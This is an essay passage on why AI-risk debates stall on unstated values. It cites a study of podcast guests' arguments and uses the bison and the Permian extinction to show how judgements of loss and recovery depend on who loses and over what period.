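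People often leave their values unstated when they argue about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, many of whom work on AI. Speakers left about 42 per cent of their value premises unstated, against 9 per cent of their claims about present facts. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. But two people who agree on that can still disagree completely about whether it would be acceptable for humanity to live comfortably under AI rule, and this disagreement stays hidden if they don't state their values.

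### Whose loss, over what period, and whether it can be undone

A comparison can support a judgement about value only if it is clear who loses, over what period, and whether the loss can be reversed. The answers can differ widely within a single case, such as that of the American bison. Hunters reduced the herds from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand by the late 1880s. The species has since recovered to several hundred thousand, most of them on ranches, but its recovery did not benefit the animals that were shot. The peoples of the Great Plains who had lived from the herds lost their main source of food and much of their independence, and have regained little of their land.

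Whether a system counts as having recovered can depend solely on the period over which it is judged. Klotz notes that ecosystems took eight or nine million years to regain their earlier diversity after the Permian–Triassic extinction, 252 million years ago. Life on Earth did recover, but it took nearly thirty times as long as our species has existed. Someone who says that the world would recover from an AI catastrophe could mean that people would rebuild within a few generations, or that something else would eventually take their place.
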